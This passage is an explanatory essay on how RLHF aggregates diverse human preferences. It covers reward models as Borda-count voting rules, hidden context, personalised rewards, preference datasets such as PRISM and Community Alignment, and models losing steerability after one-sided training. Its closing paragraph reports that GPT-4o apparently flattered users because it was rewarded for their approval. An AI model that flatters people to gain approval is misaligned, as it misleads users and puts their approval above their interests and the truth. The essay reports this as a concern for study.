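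Without a real reference model, the policy lost its fluency, and one output was mostly the word "thank". Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, and a reward model trained on sensible text may not give the meaningless ones low enough scores. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to answers that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and by 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

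Both figures measure agreement with a reward model, and no readers took part. The 41% also comes from a run in which the researchers divided the reward by 0.1, which alone turns a 60% preference into 98%. The answers did not become more varied either. In the Llama run behind the 29% figure, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 and the answers more than doubled in length.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, object that such an entropy bonus encourages randomness whatever the answers contain, so ten nearly identical ornate paragraphs would count as variety. They propose adding a penalty when the model puts probability on answers that resemble each other.

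Matching the proportions is also not always the right aim. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether customers would rather have a vegan dish or a spicy meat one. The chain needs to know whether the split is 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a collapsed model would mislead it. But suppose a model writes one passage for each reader without knowing who the reader is, and 60% of readers prefer plain prose while 40% prefer another style. If the model always writes plain prose, 60% of readers get what they prefer. If it matches the proportions, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching gives some readers in the minority the style they prefer, but the model can please everyone only if it knows which reader it is writing for.

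### The reward model as a voting rule

With more than two styles on offer, the reward model may not match the majority's preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a labeler's taste. It proves that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

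Take five readers and three versions of a passage:

| Readers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plain | Ornate | Overwrought |
| 2 | Ornate | Overwrought | Plain |

The plain version wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average is 60%. The ornate version wins 40% against the plain one and 100% against the overwrought one, for an average of 70%. The overwrought version averages 20%. The reward model therefore scores the ornate version highest, although 60% of readers prefer the plain one. The fitted reward gap between these two versions is 0.31, so starting from equal probabilities, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes ornate prose 95% of the time.

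These readers still prefer plain to ornate by 60 to 40. Adding an overwrought version to the comparisons reversed the outcome, so which answer wins depends partly on which other answers labelers happened to see. The result can be defended, since the ornate version is nobody's last choice and the plain version is last for two readers in five. But it would surprise a developer who thinks that RLHF follows the majority.

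Labelers can also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three readers who like plain prose falsely ranked the overwrought version above the ornate one, the ornate version's average would fall to 40% and the plain version would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that hidden context does little harm when its effects amount to random noise that is independent and similar for every answer. The reward model then ranks answers by their average value to people. A tired labeler's mistakes may come close to such noise, but tastes do not, because a liking for ornament raises the value of some answers and lowers that of others.

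Comparisons also omit how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and minus one point to each of the other 80%, who find it annoying. Mentioning it is then worth 1.2 points per student on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many it has.

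They propose that the reward model give each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range means that people probably disagree about the answer. They tested this on data in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when they trained on each set alone, but only 53% when they combined the sets. The method can therefore warn a developer that a single score is hiding a conflict, even without information about who the labelers were, but it does not show which score applies to which reader.

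### Rewards for particular readers

A personalised reward model adds the reader to its input, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), where u stands for a person or group. Learning a separate model for everyone would take far too much data. A common economy is to learn a few shared scores and give each reader their own weights:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) × r₁(x, y) + w₂(u) × r₂(x, y) + …

One score might reflect ornament and another humour, and a reader who dislikes ornament would have a negative weight on it.

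Modelling each reader's taste separately could greatly improve predictions for minorities. Suppose readers follow their own taste in 80% of comparisons and choose against it in the rest. With the 60 to 40 split, a single score that favours plain prose predicts 80% of the majority's choices but only 20% of the minority's. A model fitted to each reader's taste would predict 80% for both groups. A few choices could be enough to identify that taste. A new reader has a 40% chance of preferring ornate prose, and after three ornate choices in a row the chance rises to 98%. Real tastes have many more dimensions, so identifying them would take more choices.

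PRISM suggests how much room there is for such methods. For the American sample, Kirk and colleagues looked for the model that participants would choose most often when shown it beside three others. Participants would choose the best one only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the other 55% must reflect the prompt and ordinary variation between answers rather than lasting tastes. The researchers also steered many conversations towards values and controversy, where people disagree most.

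One simulation let a small group choose a single model for everyone. Compared with a representative panel, a panel of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but suited non-white participants less well.

Knowing who made each choice is not enough if the answers people choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. The comparison used two scales from research on values, one from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. By the researchers' measure, the models' answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. Each person's position rests on a modest number of choices, so some of the spread among people is noise. But when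 the researchers sampled four answers from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

Labelers who see four secular answers cannot express a preference for a traditional one, and labelers who see only plain paragraphs cannot express a taste for ornament. A model whose outputs have lost their variety therefore also produces poor data for training the next model.

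The remedy was to ask one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then tried to train Llama models towards each end of the two scales. With ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time. With the deliberately varied answers, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, counting a win when an answer expressed the intended value more strongly. The experiment shows that models can learn a minority's values from varied answers, but not how well a model would predict a particular reader's choices.

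Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which gives a personalised model more data about each person. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also study where people disagree.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

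Developers could avoid personalised rewards by training one default style and letting users ask for another, but only if the model can still produce the alternative. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers reflecting opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained three models towards one side at a time and tracked what happened to the other side.

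The models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly every new question. With more training, they increasingly gave the trained answer even when told explicitly to answer from the opposing view. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. The effect spread to subjects that the training had left out, and eventually to answers in the models' own words.

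Dierking and colleagues showed the models both answers and asked which one expressed a given view. The models failed on largely the same questions where steering had failed, so they were mostly not refusing to be steered. The researchers then gave the most heavily trained Llama models brief practice on these recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models' default mostly stayed the same. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery.

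The training shows that a strong default can damage a model's ability to follow a reader who asks for something else, and that developers may be able to repair the damage separately. It does not show that ordinary chat models have lost the ability to write ornate prose, because it was deliberately one-sided and concerned values.

Dierking and colleagues also propose letting the developer set how often each perspective should appear. For the best policy under their objective,

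share of a perspective ∝ ( share after ordinary RLHF )^(1 − α) × ( target share )^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and sets the strength of the correction. If ordinary training gives 98% plain prose and the target is 60%, an α of 0.5 brings the share down to only 90%, and an α of 0.9 brings it to 68%. Within each style, the relative probabilities of the answers stay as RLHF left them, so the best ornate passages remain the most likely ornate ones. This avoids much of the indiscriminate spreading that an entropy bonus causes. The evidence so far is a preliminary test on one model in two settings, and somebody still has to choose the target.

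### Teaching labelers a standard or asking the reader

One response is that writing is a craft, and that much apparent disagreement comes from untrained judges. Labelers can learn to notice a clumsy rhythm or an unearned ending. In the 2020 summarisation study, researchers who discussed their disagreements reached about 95% agreement. Gooding and Mansoor cite earlier work in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with those of experts. On this view, developers should train labelers better and keep one standard.

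In the same literature, even experts needed meetings to reconcile their ratings, so judges partly negotiate the standard they share. Teaching a model a standard also means choosing which readers to serve. In the study of passages in the style of famous authors, writers with professional training usually rejected the prompted models' work, while general readers slightly preferred it. A reward model trained on the experts' preferences would have served general readers worse, by their own judgment.

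The opposing view is that there is no single standard for a quality such as style, so the reward must depend on the reader. Ouyang and colleagues partly agree. They write that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, suggest models that adapt to particular groups, and propose giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text affects that group most.

Whether labelers disagree about craft or taste depends on the quality they are judging. If they change their minds once someone points out what they missed, as they probably would with a plot hole, the disagreement was about craft, and training them will help. If they see the same things and still consistently choose differently across passages, as is probably the case with a fondness for long sentences, the average of their choices doesn't represent anyone's taste.

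Fitting rewards to each user's preferences could encourage flattery. OpenAI suspects that GPT-4o flattered its users because it was rewarded for their approval. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests. A developer could let each reader's choices determine how ornate the prose is, but have labelers with time to check its accuracy judge that instead.
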